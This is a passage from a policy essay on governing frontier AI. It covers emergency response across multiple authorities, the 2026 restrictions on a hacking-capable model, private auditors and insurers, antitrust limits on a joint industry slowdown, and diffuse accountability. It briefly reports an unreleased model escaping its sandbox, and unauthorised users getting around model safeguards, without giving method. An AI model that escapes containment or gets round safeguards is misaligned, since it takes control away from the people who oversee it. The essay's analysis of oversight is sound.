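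| Autonomous weapons, until drafting could start | 13 years | 22 to 39 |

Nobody knows whether the trend could continue for 13 years. But even if negotiators worked as quickly as those of 1947, AI agents could handle tasks two to four times as large by the end of the talks as at the start. A treaty that describes particular models will probably be out of date when it takes effect, so its members need an easy way to update it. Members of the ozone treaty can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, without waiting for every country to ratify the change.

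Slow treaty-making would delay a world authority, as its critics often point out. Cihon and colleagues expect talks on new technologies to take longer when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments. Both are true of AI. They would also delay a network of authorities that needed a common rule on dangerous training, because the United States and China would still have to agree on it.

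A network has the advantage that some members can start before the others agree. The G7 produced its code of conduct for AI developers in about five months in 2023. It could move that quickly partly because the code is voluntary and the members are allies. Binding rules take longer, even within one region. The European Commission, for example, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. But a world body would need only one long negotiation if its founding treaty let it make new rules by vote.

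### Detecting, deciding and acting

In an emergency, the response time is the total time it takes to notice the danger, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. If a company takes 60 days to notice that criminals are using its model to break into banks, cutting a regulator's decision time from five days to one hardly helps.

Suppose five authorities learn of a danger at the same moment and need 2, 5, 10, 30 and 90 days to decide and act. How long a response takes depends on the rule that connects their decisions.

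| Rule | Days until the danger stops |
|---|---|
| Any one authority can halt it | 2 |
| Three of the five must agree | 10 |
| All five must agree and work at the same time | 90 |
| All five must agree and each waits for the one before | 137 |

Many authorities can therefore act much faster or much slower than one. A single world authority as quick as the average of the five would take about 27 days, which is slower than the first two rules and faster than the others.

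The two-day figure assumes that any of the five authorities can stop the danger on its own. If only the authority in the country where the danger arises can stop it, and the danger is equally likely to arise in any of the five countries, the average wait is again about 27 days, and one time in five it is 90 days. A network gains speed from its fastest member only when that member controls something the dangerous project needs, such as chips or servers.

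Letting any authority halt a project produces more false alarms, just as requiring every reviewer's approval does. If five authorities each wrongly halt 5% of safe projects, independently of one another, together they would halt about 23%. Restarting can then be slow, because if any authority can halt a project, all five must consent before it resumes. In the example, the halt comes after two days and the restart after as many as 90.

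### Errors that nobody can undo

The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on whether mistakes can be reversed. Trial and error works only if people can still change course after seeing the result, as the fishers and farmers in Elinor Ostrom's research usually could.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a new kind of model over the next ten years. There is an 80% chance that the model is safe and brings benefits of 10 a year, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and does harm of 30 a year. Either a year of use or a year of careful testing would show whether it is safe.

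If the government can withdraw the model, allowing it at once has an expected value of 2 in the first year (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). In each of the other nine years it is 8, because the government would have withdrawn the model by then if it were dangerous. The total is 74. Testing for a year first gives 72, so trial and error is slightly better.

If the government can't withdraw the model, allowing it at once is worth only 2 a year, or 20 in total, while testing first is still worth 72. Testing first becomes the better choice even though the odds and the harm per year haven't changed. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point in 1974 that keeping one's options open has a value of its own when a choice is irreversible and better information is on its way.

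The argument is stronger for a catastrophe that would destroy the institutions meant to learn from it. If each of 100 new models had an independent 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one would be only about 37%.

For irreversible harms, then, authorities have to act on evidence of what a model could do, before anyone has seen it do harm. Chesterman mentions a difficulty with this that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Regulators can act easily at an early stage, but they know little then, and by the time they know more, change has become expensive. Testing before release reduces this problem, but only for dangers that someone has thought to test for.

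Some AI decisions are much easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone, but published weights cannot be recalled. A wrongful halt is usually easier to correct than a wrongful release, though it can also do lasting harm if hospitals depend on the model or defenders need it to repair their software before attackers get a similar one.

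### Worms, banks and a pandemic

Computer security is the most encouraging precedent for a network. In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, infected about a tenth of the computers then connected to the internet within a day. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) describes the response as fragmented. The United States set up an emergency centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, and other countries, companies and universities formed their own teams. After another worm in 1989 revealed poor communication between the teams, they created the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1990 to exchange information and coordinate across borders.

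No member of FIRST runs internet security. Komaitis argues that AI governance should develop the same way, with capable testing institutes in many countries sharing methods and incident reports. This would be a good way to speed up detection. It would help less with the other two steps, because an emergency team can recommend a fix but usually can't make anyone install it.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 showed how unevenly independent actors respond to a threat. WannaCry was a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) reports that it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. On the evening of the attack, an independent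 researcher stopped the spread by registering a web domain that the program checked. He could act without waiting for anyone's permission. An attack without such a flaw would have lasted longer.

Independent authorities can also act together, as they have in finance. On 8 October 2008, six central banks, including those of the United States, Britain and the euro area, all cut their interest rates. Each already had the legal power to do so, and their officials knew one another well. Even so, the cuts came more than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and over a year after credit markets seized up.

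Governments coordinated late and poorly on COVID-19. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, about a month after China reported the first cluster of cases. Many governments then did little for weeks, and an independent panel later called February 2020 a lost month. After that, each country set its own policy. Wilkinson and colleagues contrast Sweden's mostly voluntary measures with China's strict restrictions on movement, and describe governments competing for vaccines despite their common interest in controlling the disease. Official figures record more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of the full toll are several times higher.

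The slowest step in early 2020 was getting governments to respond to COVID-19, not detecting it or declaring an emergency. The WHO had members almost everywhere and a procedure for declaring emergencies, but it couldn't make governments act. A world AI authority that could only issue warnings might fail in the same way.

### The response to Claude Mythos

In 2026 governments had to react to a general-purpose AI model that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and said it had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that defenders could use the model first.

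| Days after the announcement | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 April | Anthropic gives about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview |
| 22 | 29 April | An official says the White House opposes extending access to 120 organisations |
| 56 | 2 June | President Trump signs an order creating voluntary tests |
| 66 | 12 June | The government bars foreigners from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off |
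| 80 | 26 June | The government lets about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 85 | 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available worldwide again |
| 116 | 1 August | Deadline for the testing framework, which the White House says it met |

Detection was quick because the developer itself found the danger and chose to report it. Anthropic briefed several American agencies before the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The company also decided who could use the model, but a small group of unauthorised users got in on the first day. The danger was also less unusual than it looked, at least in part. The founder of a security company showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

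*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, cites reports that the discussions largely left out the European Union and that it was unclear whether the AI Office had access to the model. CMS notes that the AI Act could apply even if Anthropic blocked European users, if someone used the model to hack systems in Europe. But the Commission could not yet enforce those rules in April.

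A single authority can evidently be slow when its own departments want different things, as the American government's did with Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model while the Pentagon was trying to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, The Next Web reports. The White House opposed wider civilian access while preparing to let more federal agencies use Mythos. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) found that nine weeks after the announcement, agency technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to get the model and use it on their own networks.

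Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had seemed ready to sign an order on testing in late May but abruptly postponed it. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version changed this to 30 days.

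Under the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

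By late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review, and the White House was urging Meta to join them (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). On 4 August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework was complete and that officials were discussing the next steps. So the government took almost four months from the announcement of Mythos to design voluntary tests that cover only hacking. That is fast for a government but slow compared with AI development.

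The halt in June was much faster. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says a letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and by the next day they were offline worldwide.

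One department could do this because it already had powers over exports. But those powers depend on whether someone is American or foreign. The reported worry was that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and an American could use that too. The order stopped the supposed danger only because Anthropic could not comply more narrowly.

The alarm may have been false. The letter contained no specific details, and Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, so its account warrants some caution. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic later said that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the original safeguards were probably good enough.

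Restarting the models took 18 days and involved more authorities than stopping them had. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had still not signed off three days after the Commerce Secretary cleared Mythos 5 for some American users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If stopping the models was a mistake, the delay was tolerable because the company could switch them back on.

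Cooperation between countries may have weakened since. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. In September, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing (Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). This required no change in law, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on voluntary access to detect dangers early.

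### Triggers, standing powers and hotlines

Wilkinson and colleagues, who wrote for the London think tank Chatham House shortly before Mythos appeared, recommend that governments prepare for an AI crisis. Governments would draft treaties that they could adopt quickly, give testing institutes a formal role in emergencies, and create emergency powers that take effect under specified conditions. *Global Governance of AI*, a list of international AI initiatives kept by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, includes none that covers emergency response.

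Authorities can make the slow decision before an emergency by agreeing on a trigger in advance. The five authorities in the example might agree that a certain test result will halt a project everywhere for 14 days. The slowest authority would take its 90 days to decide before anything had gone wrong, and the halt would begin as soon as the fastest one had confirmed the result. The agreement would also have to specify what happens on day 15. If all five must agree to renew the halt, the slowest authority can end it by doing nothing, but if all five must agree to lift it, the same authority can keep a safe project closed.

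A trigger works across borders only if the authorities know what it is and trust the test. The American threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which take no money from the developers, check the assessments. Britain or China can hardly agree to halt a project based on a threshold that the United States won't disclose, though some secrecy is reasonable because a published hacking test could help attackers.

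Standing powers matter even more than triggers, as the central banks and the Commerce Department showed, but they can also do harm quickly. During the June dispute, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set by law. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly want courts and legislatures to supervise emergency powers. A sensible design would let an official impose a short halt at once and require a court to review the evidence within days, which would be almost as quick as the June halt and much harder to abuse.

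Hotlines are cheaper and easier to agree on. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a message from the Soviet leader, and the two governments set up a direct link the next year. Such a link could help if an AI system attacked Chinese networks from American servers and Beijing had to decide whether the attack was deliberate. But a hotline works only if the other side answers. The United States and China already had a military hotline in February 2023, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

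### Does it take a crisis?

Some scholars think governments will not coordinate on AI until something goes badly wrong. Chesterman calls it a "harsh truth" that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wilkinson and colleagues agree that binding coordination on frontier AI is nearly impossible under present conditions. They think a crisis could make doing nothing a worse option and weaken the governments and companies that usually block action.

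The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 is good evidence that separate governments can act quickly. They adopted a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents that September, and it took effect in October. They could move so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on reporting accidents. The convention was modest, though, since it requires countries to report accidents but does not let anyone close a reactor.

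Crises often fail to produce such results. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the pandemic agreement that governments adopted in 2025 leaves much of the important guidance non-binding or missing. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if it harms all the major powers equally, has a clear cause, and occurs in a field that already has respected experts and working institutions. An AI disaster might easily not meet these conditions. If an American model crippled Chinese hospitals, for instance, Beijing might accuse Washington of an attack.

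The examples are also biased, because people forget the disasters that did not lead to institutions. The ozone treaty shows that governments can sometimes act on a scientific warning before many people have suffered. Mythos was a similar warning, and within months it led an administration that disliked regulation to set up tests, though these were voluntary and only domestic. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, more than 30 countries called for mandatory testing and for exploring a new institution that could, among other things, convene governments when AI crosses a dangerous threshold.

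Waiting for a crisis before acting is reasonable only if the first crisis is survivable. This is likely for AI-assisted fraud or hacking, and governments with draft rules ready could use the opportunity well. But governments might not be persuaded to act against an irreversible catastrophe until it had already happened.

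## Who is accountable when governments and companies share control?

Draft rules help in a crisis only if somebody has the power and the will to apply them. Private companies hold much of that power, which is why Chesterman objected to the "we" in Maas's 2025 book. A few firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, while Maas treats companies mainly as participants in institutions that states run.

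Governments themselves often accept this division. Chesterman points out that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with international law by 2030, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

States can still overrule companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted in July that Washington had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models within five weeks. So in practice, companies make most decisions and a government occasionally steps in. The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defined accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, and may then face consequences. For decisions about frontier models, it is often unclear who that forum is.

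### When does a private body count as an authority?

The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* recalls that Thomas Hobbes, who distrusted private bodies that exercised independent judgement inside a state, compared such corporations to worms in a man's entrails. One test of a private body's authority is whether other people have to follow its rules. A company that lobbies against a bill is only an interested party, because lawmakers can ignore it. It becomes an authority when others would lose too much by refusing its rules.

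In a study of private environmental rules, Jessica Green (2014) distinguished authority that governments delegate to private bodies from authority that private bodies gain by persuading others to adopt their rules. Europe's medical device certifiers have the first kind. Frontier AI developers mostly have the second, since no government asked them to decide how a billion people may use AI.

Early in 2026, Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense not to use its model Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. If the military had depended on Claude, the company's terms would in effect have limited what a government could do. But the Pentagon could buy from rivals, and it tried to remove Anthropic from its supply chain. Whether a company is an authority over a customer or only an interested party can therefore depend on whether the customer can replace it.

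Having authority doesn't make a private body accountable. That depends on who can overrule it and what happens when it fails.

| Private authority | Who can overrule it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The company's leaders, or a government with powers over the model | The company usually investigates itself, and in a few places it may face a fine |
| Technical standard | The members of the standards body, or a government that stops recognising the standard | Every product that follows the standard may share the fault |
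| Independent auditor | The regulator that accredits it, while the client can replace it | Victims may sue, with very uncertain results |
| Insurer | Insurance regulators and courts | It pays up to the policy's limit, and victims bear the rest |
| Licensed private regulator | The government that licensed it | The government can withdraw the licence, if it notices in time |

### Frameworks, standards, auditors and insurers

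A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes commercial sense, but it means the least careful developer can weaken the rules of the others.

California's SB 53 makes these frameworks partly enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, but that is very little for a company that spends billions on computers. The developer can also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

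Companies sometimes restrain themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The company chose to pause and could resume whenever it wanted. In September it was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Outsiders would have found it hard to tell how much of any slowdown was due to caution and how much to the shortage.

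More people help write a technical standard than a company framework, but those who turn up can vote in their own interest. In 1980 the members of an American fire-safety association voted on whether to approve plastic conduit for electrical wiring. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies in 1988, years after that edition of the code had come out without the plastic. Writing AI standards takes a lot of experts' time, which large developers can spare more easily than charities or small countries.

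Independent auditors can find problems that a developer has overlooked or hidden, but only if they have enough access. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women before regulators stopped it in 2010. The German auditor TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such auditors have no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine the devices themselves, though they must act on signs of a problem. PIP was bankrupt, and women sought compensation from the auditor. French courts held it liable to some of them, while Germany's highest civil court rejected a claim.

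Anthropic has promised its auditors much better access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. But a company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily, as Britain's testing institute reportedly found with Mythos 5.1.

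Insurers have an incentive to prevent accidents because they pay for them. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured and charged less for safe ones. An AI insurer might likewise require a developer to secure its weights. Insurance works less well as the possible harm grows. If an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would do $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 billion expects to pay only $10 million a year, so its premium reflects a thousandth of the expected damage. Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. In 2025 several large ones asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary company policies.

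### Regulatory markets and the credit rating agencies

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed. A California bill, SB 813, proposed something similar in 2025, with some protection from lawsuits for certified developers, but it stalled.

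The proposal addresses a serious weakness of public regulators, which struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay. A private regulator could charge enough to hire good people, but it might be lenient to avoid losing customers.

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. American regulators officially recognised some agencies and let many banks and funds hold certain investments only if a recognised agency rated them highly. The banks that created the investments chose and paid the agencies. According to the official American inquiry into the crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

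Even honest agencies would have produced inflated ratings. Suppose three agencies estimate a security's quality, each with an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each agency is right on average, but the highest of the three estimates is about 0.85 too high on average. A bank that publishes only the best rating misleads investors even if no one lies. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that this problem gets worse as assets become more complex, because honest estimates then differ more. The same problem could arise with frontier models, which are at least as hard to assess as mortgage securities.

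Hardly anyone could overrule the credit rating agencies. In 2006 Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission inspect them but forbade it to regulate the substance of their ratings. The agencies argued in court that the First Amendment protected their ratings as opinions. Standard & Poor's parent company paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017 to settle claims over their ratings. Both agencies kept their official recognition, and issuers still pay for most ratings.

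Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would have more power than the Commission had, because it would judge private regulators by their results. This could work well for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for a government to compare one regulator's record with another's. But it would work badly for a catastrophe that might happen only once, because no regulator would have a failure on its record before the catastrophe happened.

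Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited polluted less. Governments could do the same for audits of AI developers, at least in countries that require them.

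### A limit measured in perplexity

Developers have also begun to seek rules that would bind all of them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by late July 2026, the industry largely agreed that it might soon have to slow down but that no company could realistically do so alone. Senior executives were among the staff who petitioned Washington that month, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). By September, developers were also urging rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

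On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal therefore does not yet provide accountability as Bovens defines it.

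OpenAI prefers to measure ability by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. If it assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the tokens that actually come next, its loss is −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a score that developers agree not to go below.

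Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code. For example, two models could have the same loss after the first stage even if one company then trained its model extensively to break into computers.

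Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, and Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The member doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than counting compute, because developers keep learning to do more with the same number of chips. Even without a limit, the published figures let outsiders see progress that the two companies had kept secret.

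### What competition law allows

Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had already challenged this kind of coordination in a federal court in California. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers sued six days later. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but they object to a deal that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

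The distinction follows American law fairly closely. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which usually include agreements to restrict what they produce. A company may still decide on its own to sell less or develop its products more slowly. Companies may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all, because the Constitution protects their right to petition the government.

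Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In the 1970s an American engineers' association forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. An agreement between AI companies to stop training at a certain perplexity would face a similar problem, since it would also be meant to limit competition in the name of safety.

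The lawsuit looks fairly weak on the facts, because four executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily agreed to do anything. Altman and Brockman's proposal would be riskier if rivals accepted it, since it asks for an actual agreement. Enforcing that agreement would add to the risk. A court won't enforce an illegal agreement, and if the companies persuaded chip suppliers to cut off a rival that broke the limit, the rival could sue them for an unlawful boycott.

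Regulators have good reason to suspect technical agreements between rivals. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could likewise use a common safety limit to avoid the cost of doing better, or to keep a newcomer from catching up.

Congress could exempt only the useful part of such cooperation from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Amodei asked for a similarly narrow waiver for safety discussions, Huamani reports, while Altman said companies could begin the work without one. Senator Josh Hawley answered that there was "no world" in which he would grant such an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. An exemption for sharing test results and incident reports would risk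 much less collusion than one for slowing development.

The safest legal route is for governments to set the limit. Three days after the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, with common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. An administration that rejects regulation blocks this route too, and the companies can't lawfully set the limit in the government's place.

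### Six ways to decay

Shared control can also get worse over time. In *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?*, McGinnis, Baldwin and Thiel (2020) identified six conditions that a polycentric system that once worked well may drift into through its normal operation. All three later worked on the review by Baldwin and colleagues that found mixed results in the field.

| Form of decay | What it means | A possible case in AI |
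|---|---|---|
| Structural inequities | Those with more influence use it to gain still more | A few developers help write the rules that bind them |
| Incremental bias | Authorities make small changes when the problem needs a large one | Governments add reporting duties while AI agents improve within months |
| High complexity | Few people can understand or use the system | Each jurisdiction has its own thresholds, deadlines and definitions |
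| Deep structural fissures | Authorities divide into hostile camps | The United States and China restrict each other's supplies |
| Coordination failures | Authorities duplicate work, contradict one another or leave gaps | European officials learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a blog post |
| Lack of normative clarity | People no longer agree on what the system is for | Governments want to win the race and to make it safer |

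All six conditions are present in AI governance to some degree, but they don't all count as decay. The division between the United States and China is older than any AI institution, and nobody has yet built coordination that could decay. In these respects the system never worked well, which is arguably worse than decay.

Structural inequity counts as decay because it reinforces itself. A company with a better model earns more, hires more of the experts regulators depend on, and gains more influence over the next law. Authorities can correct this if some have their own experts and income.

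Incremental bias may be the hardest problem to fix, because polycentric systems also learn through gradual adjustment. Each new reporting law is sensible and upsets few people, but every government can end up with such a law without any of them having the power to stop a dangerous project.

Complexity weakens control less than companies often suggest, because large developers have plenty of lawyers to deal with it. It harms the public more, since someone who loses a job because of a faulty AI system may have to work out whether to complain to an employment tribunal, a data protection authority or the developer.

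### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a further difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Each can truthfully say that others were involved too.

The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, is a clear example. In April 2014 the city began taking its drinking water from the local river to save money, while a state-appointed manager held the powers of the city's elected officials. The state's environmental agency did not require the city to treat the water to stop it corroding old pipes, and lead got into the water. A scientist at the federal Environmental Protection Agency warned about the lead in June 2015, but the agency did not use its emergency powers until January 2016. City, state and federal officials blamed one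 another. The main criminal cases were later dismissed, and nobody went to prison.

*Breaking bad* compares Flint with New York City. Both cities' water systems have the same basic structure of shared federal, state and local authority, but New York's has been an international model for decades. New York's arrangement rests partly on a 1997 agreement in which the city, the state, the federal government and upstate communities wrote down what each would do and who would pay. In Flint, sharing authority became dangerous because each authority's duties were unclear.

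The volunteer's dilemma, a simple model that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann named in 1985, shows why adding authorities can make inaction more likely. Suppose any one of *N* authorities can prevent an accident but loses 1 by doing so, and each loses 10 if none acts. An authority on its own will always act. If there are several and they can't communicate, each may hope that another will act. An authority loses 1 if it acts and an average of 10*q*ᴺ⁻¹ if it waits, where *q* is the chance that each of the others waits. When those losses are equal, no authority can do better by changing its behaviour, and *q* is 0.1 to the power of 1/(*N* − 1).

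| Number of authorities | Chance that each one waits | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |

Extra reviewers catch more dangers only if each checks as carefully as it would alone. The remedy is to name one authority that must act first and let the others step in if it doesn't. Aviation works roughly like this. The country where an aircraft crashes normally has to investigate, and the countries of its manufacturer and airline may take part. No such rule covers an AI system that a company trains in one country, runs on servers in another and loses control of in a third.

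After an AI accident, the developer could say that an evaluator had passed its model. The evaluator could reply that it saw only what the developer showed it, and the government could say that the tests were voluntary. All three statements might be true. With some AI systems, there may be even fewer people to blame. Software on a public blockchain, a record that many independent computers maintain together, can have no identifiable operator, or one who can no longer switch it off.

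Chesterman proposes that, at a minimum, people must always be able to trace an AI system's actions to a person, a company or a state. This would help courts and regulators, who can divide the blame later but first need to identify someone to hold responsible.

### People whose governments hold no lever

Accountability is weakest for people whose governments have no power over any developer. A Bolivian whose savings disappear because of an American AI model can't vote in the United States, and Bolivia's government can't inspect the developer or cut off its chips. Even if American institutions worked perfectly, they would still answer to American voters.

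Developers have acknowledged this problem for years. OpenAI's 2023 *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds of AI systems, and admitted that the company did not know how to design a mechanism for this. OpenAI then gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ideas. That same year, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose principles for a model and trained a research version on the results. Both experiments were worthwhile, but each company decided what to do with the results, and no participant could stop a release.

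OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* goes further and says that no company or oligopoly should control the basic architecture of society. An agreement among four developers on how intelligent AI may become would be hard to reconcile with that principle, even if they meant well. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the post in which Altman and Brockman made their proposal, itself credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

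Weaker states have some leverage. A country with many users can threaten to close its market, and one with important minerals can bargain over them. But this leverage depends on size or luck, and people in countries with neither a large market nor important minerals still bear the risks.

### More places to appeal

Defenders of polycentric governance reply that overlapping authorities give people more places to appeal. Alex Chalmers argues in a Cosmos Institute essay, quoted in Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs*, that freedom has depended on power answering to more than one authority at a time. Chalmers wants professional bodies, universities and open-source communities to govern AI in the fields they understand, so that developers "must satisfy many masters" instead of capturing a single regulator.

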